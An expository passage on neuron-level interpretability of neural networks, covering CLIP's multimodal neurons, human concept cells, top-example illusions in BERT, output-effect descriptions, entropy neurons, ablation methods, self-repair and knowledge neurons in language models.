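Some neurons, unlike curve detectors, fire on images that don't look alike. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) describes such neurons in the image-processing half of CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match images from the internet with their captions. Neuron 244 in the second-to-last layer of one version fires on photographs of Spider-Man in costume, on comics and drawings of him, and on an image of the written word "spider". A face neuron in InceptionV1, by comparison, doesn't respond much to drawn faces or to text.

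*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports a neuron for Donald Trump in every CLIP model examined. The researchers labelled about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump, so precision is high at a high threshold. As in a recall test, they also collected photographs of named people speaking at a microphone and measured how strongly the neuron fired on each. It fired on Mike Pence and Steve Bannon too, though less strongly than on Trump. The paper compares such a neuron to a landscape of associated people, with the person as the tallest peak.

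A description based only on a neuron's strongest activations can leave out its most common trigger. The East Africa neuron's strongest activations come from flags, country names and other national symbols, but its medium activations, which are far more common, seem to be mostly about people's ethnicity.

CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of neurons, not a dedicated neuron for each person. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same work, gives a similar example for places. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the team looked for a San Francisco neuron and found none.

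Goh and colleagues compared these neurons with cells in the human brain. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, animals, buildings and objects, and in a later session saw three to eight different views of whatever had drawn a response. One cell in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, fired on all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, and barely or not at all on the other 80 pictures. In another patient, a cell fired on photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and the letters of her name.

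The team recorded 993 units, each either a single cell or a small cluster whose signals they could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same subject. Eight responded selectively to a person or thing and to its written name. The team measured consistency with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a picture of the subject draws a stronger response than some other picture. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. To count as consistent, a unit needed a higher AUC for its subject than for 99 groups of randomly chosen pictures. The median AUC of the 51 units was 0.94. Researchers now call such cells concept cells.

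Neurons in CLIP and in the human brain are similar in their selectivity. In both, a single neuron can respond to the same subject across formats that share no visual features, and also to associated subjects. According to the review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston cell also fired on a picture of Lisa Kudrow, who appeared with Aniston in the television series *Friends*. Goh and colleagues found no Aniston neuron in CLIP, but they found a *Friends* neuron that fires on Aniston.

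The similarity is not evidence that either system keeps one unit per person. Quian Quiroga and colleagues argued against this reading of their results. Some units responded to two people, and the researchers had time to test only a tiny fraction of possible pictures. They also argued that they would probably not have found effective pictures so quickly if each unit responded to only one person. If each cell responded to just one of 10,000 people and things a patient knows, the 94 pictures would include the right one for fewer than 1% of cells. In fact, 64 of the 343 single cells (19%) responded to at least one picture. The researchers chose some pictures after interviewing the patient, which improves the odds, but the gap is wide.

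The likeness also doesn't show that CLIP's neurons and concept cells do the same work. CLIP learned from captions to treat a face and a printed name alike, because both go with the same words. Its neurons respond to the word even when it is misleading. CLIP classified a photograph of a meerkat as an iPod, with a score of 95.5%, when the word "iPod" was laid over it eight times. Concept cells seem to serve memory. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings of 1,415 units in 17 patients who learned a picture story. Of these units, 86 responded to exactly one picture and to its written name. In the hippocampus and the amygdala, these cells fired more while the patient was recalling their subject, during the five seconds before the picture appeared. A neuron in CLIP's image half cannot be activated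 by recall, because its activation depends only on the image it is processing.

Concept cells don't seem to be necessary for recognising images. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that patients who have lost parts of the brain region containing these cells on both sides generally still perceive images normally. Goh and colleagues avoid the term "concept neurons" for CLIP because it might lead people to read too much into the neurons, which they prefer to think of as visual versions of topics.

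### When top examples mislead

The clearest warning about top examples comes from research on language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and looked for the ten that activated each chosen neuron most.

On questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to detect those about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". On Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, the sentences that activated it most began with dates and described historical events. On sentences from novels, the top ones described characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Each set looked coherent, so anyone who had used only one of the collections would have had a convincing description of the neuron.

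Bolukbasi and colleagues tested how often this happens. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were the ones that activated a neuron most, the ones that scored highest along a random direction in activation space, or a random draw. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random draws. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

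The researchers propose three causes of the illusion. First, the text collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences that activate a neuron most come from a different region in each. Second, sentences with similar meanings lie close together in that space, so the sentences farthest along any direction are often neighbours and share a theme whether or not the direction represents it. Third, people see patterns easily. One annotator found them in 56% of cases and another in 92%. A few odd sentences also turned up repeatedly, such as a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric that was among the top ten for 56 neurons in the Quora collection, but the illusion persisted after the researchers removed the most unusual sentences.

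The "neurons" in this study were the 768 coordinates of a vector in BERT's final layer, taken at a marker that opens each sentence. Unlike MLP neurons, these coordinates don't form a privileged basis, so it is unsurprising that random directions did equally well. That result may not hold for MLP neurons. The study's advice to test a description on several collections of text still applies to them, because any neuron's top examples depend on the texts available.

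Bolukbasi and colleagues found some patterns that held across collections when they looked beyond the top examples. They split each neuron's activation range into fifths and counted how often particular words appeared in each. For 1.9% of word-neuron pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily through all five parts in all four collections. By chance, 1.7% of pairs would show a steady trend in one collection, and almost none would in all four.

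### Several triggers for one neuron

If a neuron has several triggers, a single description has to be either too narrow or too vague, so some recent methods produce several. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents one that samples 1,000 text excerpts, spread evenly through the top 1% of a neuron's activations. A separate model converts each excerpt into a vector that represents its meaning, an algorithm groups the vectors into five clusters, and a language model describes each cluster from the 20 excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly. An earlier OpenAI project, which used a language model to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, had marked neuron 3815 in layer 47 as "possibly monosemantic", meaning that it may respond to only one thing. PRISM's five clusters for that neuron include quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and the words "a" and "an" before nouns.

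PRISM scores a description by generating new texts that match it and computing the AUC against control texts. On GPT-2 XL, the best of a neuron's five descriptions averages 0.85, while a single description from the earlier OpenAI method averages 0.64. Part of that gap comes from having five attempts, since the best of five descriptions written for other neurons still reached 0.65. The fair comparison is therefore 0.85 with 0.65, which is still a clear improvement. On the newer Llama 3.1 8B, the best description averages 0.71, and the average over all five is 0.52, close to chance.

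This way of scoring also favours narrow descriptions. The generated texts all contain the concept, so the test measures recall, and "dog" would score as well as "pet" for the pets neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues found that evaluations with generated inputs share this bias. PRISM is likely to benefit from it because it divides a neuron's behaviour into five narrower descriptions. PRISM also ignores negative activations, so it describes only one pole of a gated neuron.

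*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses several language-model agents in turn. The first reads excerpts from chat logs and web pages that strongly activate the neuron, and writes a broad description that keeps every plausible cue. The second splits this description into single conditions that can each turn out false. A third groups conditions that mean the same thing, and each group becomes a candidate trigger. The last agent rewrites each trigger's description over about five rounds, and after each round it gets a score for how well the description predicts activations on held-out text.

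The score is a correlation, and the rewriting raises it by roughly 0.05 to 0.10 in all three models tested. In the layers examined, the final scores are 0.39 to 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.55 to 0.66 for Gemma-2-2B, and 0.56 to 0.59 for Qwen3-4B. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in a neuron's activation, so much of what the neurons do remains undescribed even with a separate description for each trigger.

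NeuronScope finds about five triggers per neuron in Llama and between two and two and a half in Gemma and Qwen. The models may really differ this much, but the number also depends on how finely the agents split the first description and how readily the clustering merges the pieces. The clustering compares the wording of the conditions, not what the neuron adds to the output. NeuronScope would therefore presumably report two unrelated triggers for the neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to texts about a password cracker and about the Gospel.

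## Testing what a neuron adds to the output

Someone could list every text that activates a neuron and still not know how it affects the model's prediction of the next word, because the neuron reads its input with one set of weights and writes its output with another.

Sometimes a unit makes sense only when we know both what activates it and what it adds to the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business and financial competition and promotes words related to war. The combination fits phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither fact would suggest alone.

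A neuron's trigger and effect can also seem to contradict each other. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons in GPT-2-style models that fire far more often when the next token is a year, such as "1970", yet lower the scores of years. Anyone who read only the top-activating examples would conclude that these neurons predict years. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that they offset other neurons that promote years.

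### The direct effect on the next word

The simplest measure of an effect comes straight from the weights. Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector u, which is one row of the output matrix that follows the last block. The token's score is u · x, where x is the final residual stream. A neuron with activation a and write direction w adds a w to the stream, so the score becomes

u · (x + a w) = u · x + a (u · w)

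The last term is the neuron's direct effect on that token. For example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, the final stream without the neuron is x = (2, −6, 4), and a neuron with w = (0, 2, 1) fires at 1.5. To get probabilities, the model computes e^score for each token and divides each result by their total.

| Token | u | Score without the neuron | u · w | Direct effect | Score with the neuron | Probability |
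|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | (1, −0.5, 0) | 5 | −1 | −1.5 | 3.5 | 67% → 7% |
| "an" | (1, 0.5, 1) | 3 | 2 | +3 | 6 | 9% → 82% |
| "the" | (2, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 24% → 11% |

The neuron has no direct effect on the score of "the", but the probability of "the" still falls, because the probabilities must add up to 100%. The neuron changes the probabilities only if its direct effects differ between tokens. If u · w were 2 for all three tokens, every score would rise by 3 and no probability would change.

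The products u · w don't depend on the text, so a researcher can compute them for all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary without running the model, and sort the tokens from most promoted to most suppressed. Gurnee and colleagues found three common patterns in these lists. Prediction neurons strongly raise a small, coherent set of tokens, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050, and barely affect the rest. Suppression neurons lower such a set in the same way. Partition neurons split the vocabulary in two, for example by raising tokens that begin with a space and lowering those that don't. Kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest, can be used to find the first two kinds automatically. Prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the network, and suppression neurons outnumber them at the very end. The pattern was much the same in five Pythia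 models.

### What the calculation leaves out

The direct effect covers only one route to the output, because later attention heads and MLP neurons also read what the neuron writes. An attention head, one of the units in the attention part of a block, copies information from earlier positions, using weights that add up to one. Heads often put nearly all their weight on the marker at the start of the text. The vector they copy from there is tiny (in GPT-2 Medium's median head, 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens), so the head is effectively off. Gurnee and colleagues found that neuron 3594 in layer 4 pushes a head in layer 5 towards this state. When they deleted the neuron's contribution to the head's input, the head put less weight on the start marker and its output grew, an effect that a list of promoted tokens would not show.

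Such lists are therefore less reliable for early layers, where most of a neuron's influence still has to pass through the rest of the network. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions based on the lists predicted a unit's effects better in deeper layers.

The second omission is normalisation. Just before the output matrix, GPT-2 subtracts the average of the residual stream's entries and divides the result by their standard deviation, a step called LayerNorm. Newer models use a similar step without the subtraction. A neuron's direct effect is therefore a (u · w) / s, where s is the divisor. The divisor depends on everything in the stream, including the neuron's own output. Researchers usually take s from the original run and treat it as fixed. This does no harm for most neurons, but it hides most of what one family of neurons does.

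### The "an" neuron

English uses "an" before a vowel sound, so a model that writes one token at a time has to produce the article before the noun that determines it. Miller and Neo (2023), in *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, looked for the part of GPT-2 that makes this choice. (The token they studied includes the space before the word, and GPT-2 has separate tokens for "an" without the space and for the capitalised forms.)

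The researchers had trouble finding a text on which GPT-2 would predict "an". They gave up on GPT-2 Small and found one that worked with GPT-2 Large. In it, the speaker climbs a pear tree and picks a pear, then climbs an apple tree "and picked". The model gave "an" a probability of 64%. Without the sentence about the pear, it would have predicted other words, such as "up".

To find where this prediction came from, Miller and Neo applied the output matrix to the residual stream after each layer, as if the network ended there. This technique is called the logit lens (a logit is a score). The score of "an" relative to "a" jumped after the MLP layer of block 31.

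They then ran the text with "lemon" in place of "apple", so that the model predicted "a". During this run, they used activation patching: they replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output from the apple run, and measured how much of the original gap between "an" and "a" this restored. The two MLP layers that stood out were layer 0, which GPT-2 needs for almost everything, and layer 31. Next they patched the neurons of layer 31 one at a time, which is possible because neurons in the same layer don't take each other's output as input. Neuron 892 alone restored 50% of the gap. Patching the whole layer restored 49%, so the layer's other neurons added nothing on balance.

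Patching in this neuron's activation is enough to move the model halfway from "a" to "an" on one pair of texts. Testing whether the model needs the neuron would require removing it from the apple run. The patch also leaves half of the gap unexplained, although the logit lens had suggested that layer 31 was responsible for nearly all of it. Miller and Neo guess that a later layer raises the score of "a" on the lemon text, and that the patch barely changes that increase.

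One pair of texts can't show what a neuron usually does, so the researchers also ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model. The higher the neuron's activation, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. The trend was noisy, and other neurons probably also contribute to predicting "an". GPT-2 Large made "an" its top prediction only about 1,500 times, although the word occurred about 12,000 times.

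The weights explain the effect. The neuron's u · w is higher for "an" than for any other token, and no other neuron in the model has as high a value for "an". The neuron also has high values for "An" with and without the space, and for "an" without the space. Miller and Neo suggest that these tokens hardly affect the match because the capitalised forms are rare and the value for "an" without the space is much lower.

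A high product doesn't guarantee such a good match. When Miller and Neo searched for other neurons that stood out for a single token, they found one in layer 28 for "though", but its activation tracked predictions of "though" poorly because it also promotes "however". They then required the neuron to favour its token far above other tokens, and the token's product with that neuron to be far above its product with any other. In the five best pairs under this rule, activation correlated strongly with prediction. The best pair was a neuron in layer 33 and the letter "i".

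Neuron 892 carries out the choice of "an", but it is still unclear how the model makes that choice. Attention in layer 26 seems to bring information about "apple" to the position of "picked", and Miller and Neo found no single layer mainly responsible for activating the neuron. When a reader asked whether they had tried many pairs of words and reported the one that worked, Miller and Neo replied that "a" and "an" were the first pair they investigated.

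### How many neurons recur across models

Neuron 892 belongs to one trained model. Training starts from random weights, so a second run might not produce a similar neuron. Gurnee and colleagues tested the universality claim of *Zoom In* on single neurons under favourable conditions, using five GPT-2 Medium models that differed only in their random starting point.

For each of the 98,304 neurons in the first copy, they searched each of the other copies for the neuron whose activations correlated best with its own over 100 million tokens. Because so large a search would find some correlation by chance, they repeated it with random mixtures of each layer's neurons as a baseline. They counted a neuron as universal if its average correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary.

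Only 1,253 neurons, about 1.3%, passed. The share was similar in the small model Pythia-160M and higher in GPT-2 Small, at 4.16%. Universal neurons tend to have large weights, fire rarely and have a trigger that is easy to describe. One fires when the previous token contains a comma. Others respond to a particular letter, and 18 of the 26 letters have such a neuron. In the later layers, nearly all universal neurons are prediction, suppression or partition neurons.

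*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that universal neurons appear early and become more numerous, especially in deeper layers. More than 80% remained universal at the next stage measured. Disabling universal neurons raised the loss significantly.

Gurnee and colleagues take the low share as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. But their test counts shared neurons, not shared features. If one model represents a feature with a single neuron and another spreads it over three, the neuron fails the test even though both models have the feature. The test also compares only activations, so it finds neurons that respond to the same inputs but doesn't show whether they have the same effect on the output.

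### Neurons that set the model's confidence

Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so a neuron that keeps large weights is probably useful. Gurnee and colleagues therefore examined the neurons with the largest weights in GPT-2 Medium. Neuron 945 in the last layer, which ranked fifteenth, had nearly the same u · w for every token, with less variation than any other neuron in the model. A neuron in the last layer can affect only the final scores, but this one seemed to leave the differences between them unchanged.

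LayerNorm explains the neuron's effect. In the example above, "an", "the" and "a" have scores of 6, 4 and 3.5. Suppose the residual stream has a length of 3, which can stand in for its standard deviation here. The neuron adds a vector of length 4, at right angles to the stream, in a direction that the output matrix ignores. No score changes directly, but the stream's length grows to √(3² + 4²) = 5. LayerNorm divides by this larger number, so every score shrinks to three-fifths of what it was, giving 3.6, 2.4 and 2.1. The probability of "an" falls from 82% to 66%, while "the" rises to 20% and "a" to 15%.

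The tokens keep the same ranking, but their probabilities are more evenly spread. Entropy measures this spread. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all tokens, where p is a token's probability, and it is zero when one token has probability 1. In the example it rises from 0.85 to 1.27 bits. Neurons with this effect are called entropy neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues fixed neuron 945 at increasingly high activations and compared it with 20 random neurons. As its activation increased, the LayerNorm divisor rose sharply, entropy went up, and the rank of the correct next token barely changed. A neuron in the previous layer, which writes in nearly the opposite direction, lowered entropy. But fixing a neuron at high activations doesn't show what it does on ordinary text, and in some cases raising neuron 945's activation reduced entropy.

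In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested neurons at their natural activations. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed. Then they repeated the test with the LayerNorm divisor held at its original value, which blocks the neuron's effect through normalisation. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the change in loss was much smaller with the divisor fixed, in some cases a small fraction of the original change.

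Stolfo and colleagues also found that GPT-2 Small's output matrix shrinks about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream almost to nothing. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions. The researchers found such neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, all released between 2019 and 2024. Normalisation accounts for about 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

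On real text, the strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small, neuron 2378 in layer 11, works as a hedge. It slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents a large loss when the model is confidently wrong. In one example, the model wrongly predicts that "Mes" will continue as "Mesotherapy", and the neuron's activation reduces the resulting loss.

The neuron's effect on uncertainty is easier to see in repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues repeated a 100-token passage. GPT-2 is very confident about the second half because it can copy the first. When they stopped the neuron from rising above its average activation in the first half, entropy in the second half fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been maintaining much of the model's remaining uncertainty.

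The same study describes a second family, token frequency neurons, which move the model's predictions closer to or further from how common each token is in general. Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M moves them closer by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones, because the model on average predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies. The direct effect captures these neurons, although no short list of words would describe them.

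An entropy neuron can therefore control how a model answers without representing any topic. It may activate strongly on text about any subject, and it does not promote any particular word. A researcher who looked only at its top-activating examples and promoted tokens could easily dismiss it as noise.

Later work supports the mechanism. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares GPT-2 Medium with a version retrained to run without LayerNorm. The same three neurons stand out as entropy neurons in both, but replacing each neuron's activation with its average has almost no effect in the version without LayerNorm. That version is also worse calibrated, meaning its confidence matches its accuracy less well. Further training with LayerNorm left in place also weakened the neurons, so the training itself may explain part of the change.

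Two other studies examine entropy neurons in larger models. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that they limit how much a model copies from its prompt. In models with up to 8 billion parameters, ablating them shifted the balance between information in the prompt and knowledge from training, and the shift was larger than in about 99% of the control results. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested whether entropy neurons explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. It concludes that they don't, because the two kinds of model had largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights. But neurons with similar weights can still activate differently, and one that writes the same vector more often would change a model's confidence.

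### Labels taken from effects

Most automatic descriptions of neurons are based on the texts that activate them, so they can miss how a neuron affects the output. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has the description 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals', but Arora and colleagues found that steering it can switch the model's answer from a state's capital to the state itself.

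Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of describing units by their effects. The first, VocabProj, multiplies a unit's write direction by the output matrix, and a language model writes a description from the 50 most promoted and 50 most suppressed tokens. The second, TokenChange, runs the model being studied on 32 short random texts with the unit fixed at a high activation, and collects the tokens whose scores change most. Unlike VocabProj, TokenChange includes effects that pass through later layers.

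Each description is graded twice. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that fit the description and five that don't, and the description passes if the first five activate the unit more strongly on average. In the output test, the model under study writes text three times, once with this unit amplified and twice with other random units amplified. A second language model then picks the text that fits the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

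On 2,560 MLP neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, descriptions based on activating texts passed the input test 85.6% of the time, compared with 74% for TokenChange and 71.2% for VocabProj. On the output test, TokenChange and VocabProj did better than activating texts across the models and kinds of unit tested. Descriptions that combined activating texts with output-based information did best overall. But the output test is noisy, and the best scores on it for units in MLP layers were only about 45% to 50%.

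Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2 2B, using only features whose descriptions passed both tests. In 41% of cases the descriptions were similar. In 23% the effect was a broader version of the trigger, and in another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. These percentages may not carry over to neurons, but they suggest that a trigger often doesn't fully indicate the effect.

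Describing a feature's effect on the output can also help to find inputs that activate it. Some sparse autoencoder features do not activate on any text in a large collection. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new inputs for 1,850 of them, using the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. These inputs activated 62% of the tested features in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in MLP layers.

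A single list of promoted tokens may mix several subjects. ROTATE, the method in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, separates them. It rotates a neuron's weight vector until the vector very strongly favours a few tokens, then masks those tokens and starts again, 50 times for each vector. A penalty for rotating too far from the original keeps the resulting directions close to what the neuron computes. Without it, the method could easily find neat lists that have nothing to do with the neuron.

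The paper tests ROTATE on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Applied to a neuron's gate vector, ROTATE also predicts what activates the neuron. Depending on the layer, 46% to 71% of its descriptions picked out texts that activated the neuron more strongly than neutral texts did, compared with 33% to 49% of descriptions based on sparse autoencoders. When the researchers merged a neuron's descriptions into one, the merged description won head-to-head comparisons two to three times as often as descriptions based on activating texts. ROTATE finds its directions without running the model, but the language model that describes them also sees activating texts, so the improvement can't all come from the weights. The researchers also chose layers whose weights align closely with the vocabulary.

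All these methods describe effects in words, so they work poorly for effects that words don't capture, such as changes that depend on position in the text. VocabProj would be especially unreliable for entropy neurons. Their products u · w are nearly equal for every token, so the 50 tokens with the highest products would be close to a random draw, and a language model asked to describe them would probably find a theme anyway.

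## Switching a neuron off

Ablation tests whether a model depends on a neuron. Researchers run the model twice on the same text, once normally and once with the neuron's activation replaced by another value, and compare outputs such as the next token's score, the loss or the share of correct answers. The weights stay the same, but every later layer receives the altered residual stream.

### Three replacement values

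The most drastic option is to replace the neuron's activation with zero, which deletes its vector from the residual stream. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over many texts, which keeps the neuron's usual contribution and removes only what is particular to this text. Resample ablation replaces it with the neuron's activation on a different text. Miller and Neo did the same when they patched the "an" neuron, but to add information rather than remove it.

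The three can give very different answers. Suppose neuron N has an activation a between 3 and 7 on all real text, with an average of 4. It raises the score of "Noted", a curt reply, by a. A later neuron M does nothing while a is above 3, but lowers the score by twice the shortfall when a is below 3:

score = a − 2 × max(3 − a, 0)

On a cold reply N has an activation of 6, and on a certain warm reply 3.5.

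| Replacement | a | M's contribution | Score of "Noted" | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | 6 | |
| Average | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Value from the warm reply | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Zero | 0 | −6 | −6 | 12 |

Zeroing N causes a fall six times as large as mean ablation does. Half of that fall comes from M, which never fires on real text. Training never had to adjust M's response to a = 0, so this half doesn't show how the network writes cold replies. Another 4 points come from removing N's usual contribution, which is also present in warm replies.

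The average can also be a value the neuron rarely takes. For example, the sentiment neuron's values clustered around two peaks, so their average may fall between them. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that fixing units at their average did more damage than fixing them at zero in classifiers for small photographs. The classifiers used ReLU, which often outputs exactly zero, so the later layers had probably received zero more often than the average.

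An activation swapped in from another text is a value the neuron really takes, but it may clash with the other activations in the run. The result also depends on which text the activation comes from. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew replacements from 15 other prompts each time because the effects of single swaps varied widely.

If a behaviour weakens under more than one kind of replacement, and ablating comparable neurons does not weaken it, the neuron is probably necessary for that behaviour on the texts tested. If nothing changes, much less follows, because the measure may be too coarse to detect the loss or other units may have made up for it.

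### Selective units and important units

Morcos and colleagues asked whether the most selective units in an image classifier are also the ones it needs most. They measured selectivity by comparing a unit's average activation on its favourite class, m, with its average on all other classes, r:

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

A unit that averages 3 on the class it responds to most and 1 on the others scores 0.5. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

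Morcos and colleagues then switched off units in three classifiers and measured the rise in the loss. For handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the rise, with a correlation of 0.095. For small photographs the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, mainly in the early layers. In a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, selective units were again no more important than others. They warned that trying to understand networks through their most selective units may be misleading.

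A few months later, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the exercise but scored each class separately. In a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%. But accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points, and on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy could hardly have shown these losses, because each of the 365 equally common classes contributes at most 0.27 points to it.

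For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Zhou and colleagues picked the worst-affected of 365 classes after seeing the results, and each class had only 200 test images. But chance would not explain why the damaged classes match what the units respond to. For example, removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs.

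Zhou and colleagues also found that a neuron's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much removing it lowers overall accuracy, but a good predictor of how much accuracy falls on the worst-hit class. A claim that a neuron is responsible for beds therefore needs a test on pictures with beds. Their results also show that recognising a class depends on several neurons. Removing the five most useful neurons for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40.

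Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to develop a neuron in the first place, because it removes the neuron only after the network has learned with it, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out. Testing that requires changing the training. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds a term to the training objective that controls how selective the units become. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity matters for learning in the first passes through the training data. A neuron could therefore have been important for learning a task even if the finished network can do without it.

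### When the rest of the network compensates

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as that Honus Wagner played baseball. For each layer, they measured the direct effect on the score of the model's top token and the total effect, which is the change in that score when they ablated the layer and let all later layers recompute.

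In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though we would expect it to be at least as large because later layers lose an input they rely on. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's score, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

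This model developed such backup even though it was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. Dropout had been one explanation for the backup because it encourages spare capacity. McGrath and colleagues guess that training itself may occasionally break parts of a network, which would have the same effect.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. They found self-repair in many late heads across several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

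LayerNorm, the step that entropy neurons act through, may account for 30% of the repair. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and all the remaining scores grow. Rushing and Nanda checked this for one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on about 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in the same model, zeroing could raise the score of a token the head had been promoting, so zero ablation can hide a contribution as well as exaggerate one.

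Much of the rest came from MLP neurons that cancel what earlier parts of the network have written. When an earlier part is removed, these neurons have nothing to cancel. Only a few neurons do this on any one prompt, and they differ between prompts.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' vectors was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means a right angle. Each layer also adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's output. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models do not show this pattern. In models that do, ablating a neuron would also remove the correction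 that its output would have triggered, so the model's output would change less than the neuron's direct effect suggests.

These experiments tested how networks compensate for losing whole layers and attention heads, not single MLP neurons. One neuron adds far less than a layer, so the compensation may be weaker. Researchers can still check for it by measuring a neuron's direct effect as well as its total effect, or by ablating the neuron together with its likely substitutes.

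### Knowledge neurons

The best-known claim based on ablation is that a few neurons can express a fact. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) gave BERT sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and looked for the neurons responsible for the right answer. The version of BERT they used has 36,864 MLP neurons.

They scored each neuron with integrated gradients, the path-averaging method that Chen and colleagues later adapted. Let P(a) be the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is fixed at a, P′ the slope of P, and A the neuron's normal activation. The score is

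A × ∫ P′(tA) dt = P(A) − P(0), with t running from 0 to 1

This is the fall in probability that zero ablation of that one neuron would cause. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

A neuron might score highly on one sentence because of the sentence's grammar or wording. Dai and colleagues therefore used about nine phrasings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored at least 20% of the highest score on most of them. They first required 70% of the phrasings, then adjusted this threshold until each kind of fact had between two and five neurons on average, which gave 4.13 neurons per fact overall. Because they tuned the method to return a few neurons, this number isn't evidence that BERT stores each fact in four places.

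The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts of different kinds.

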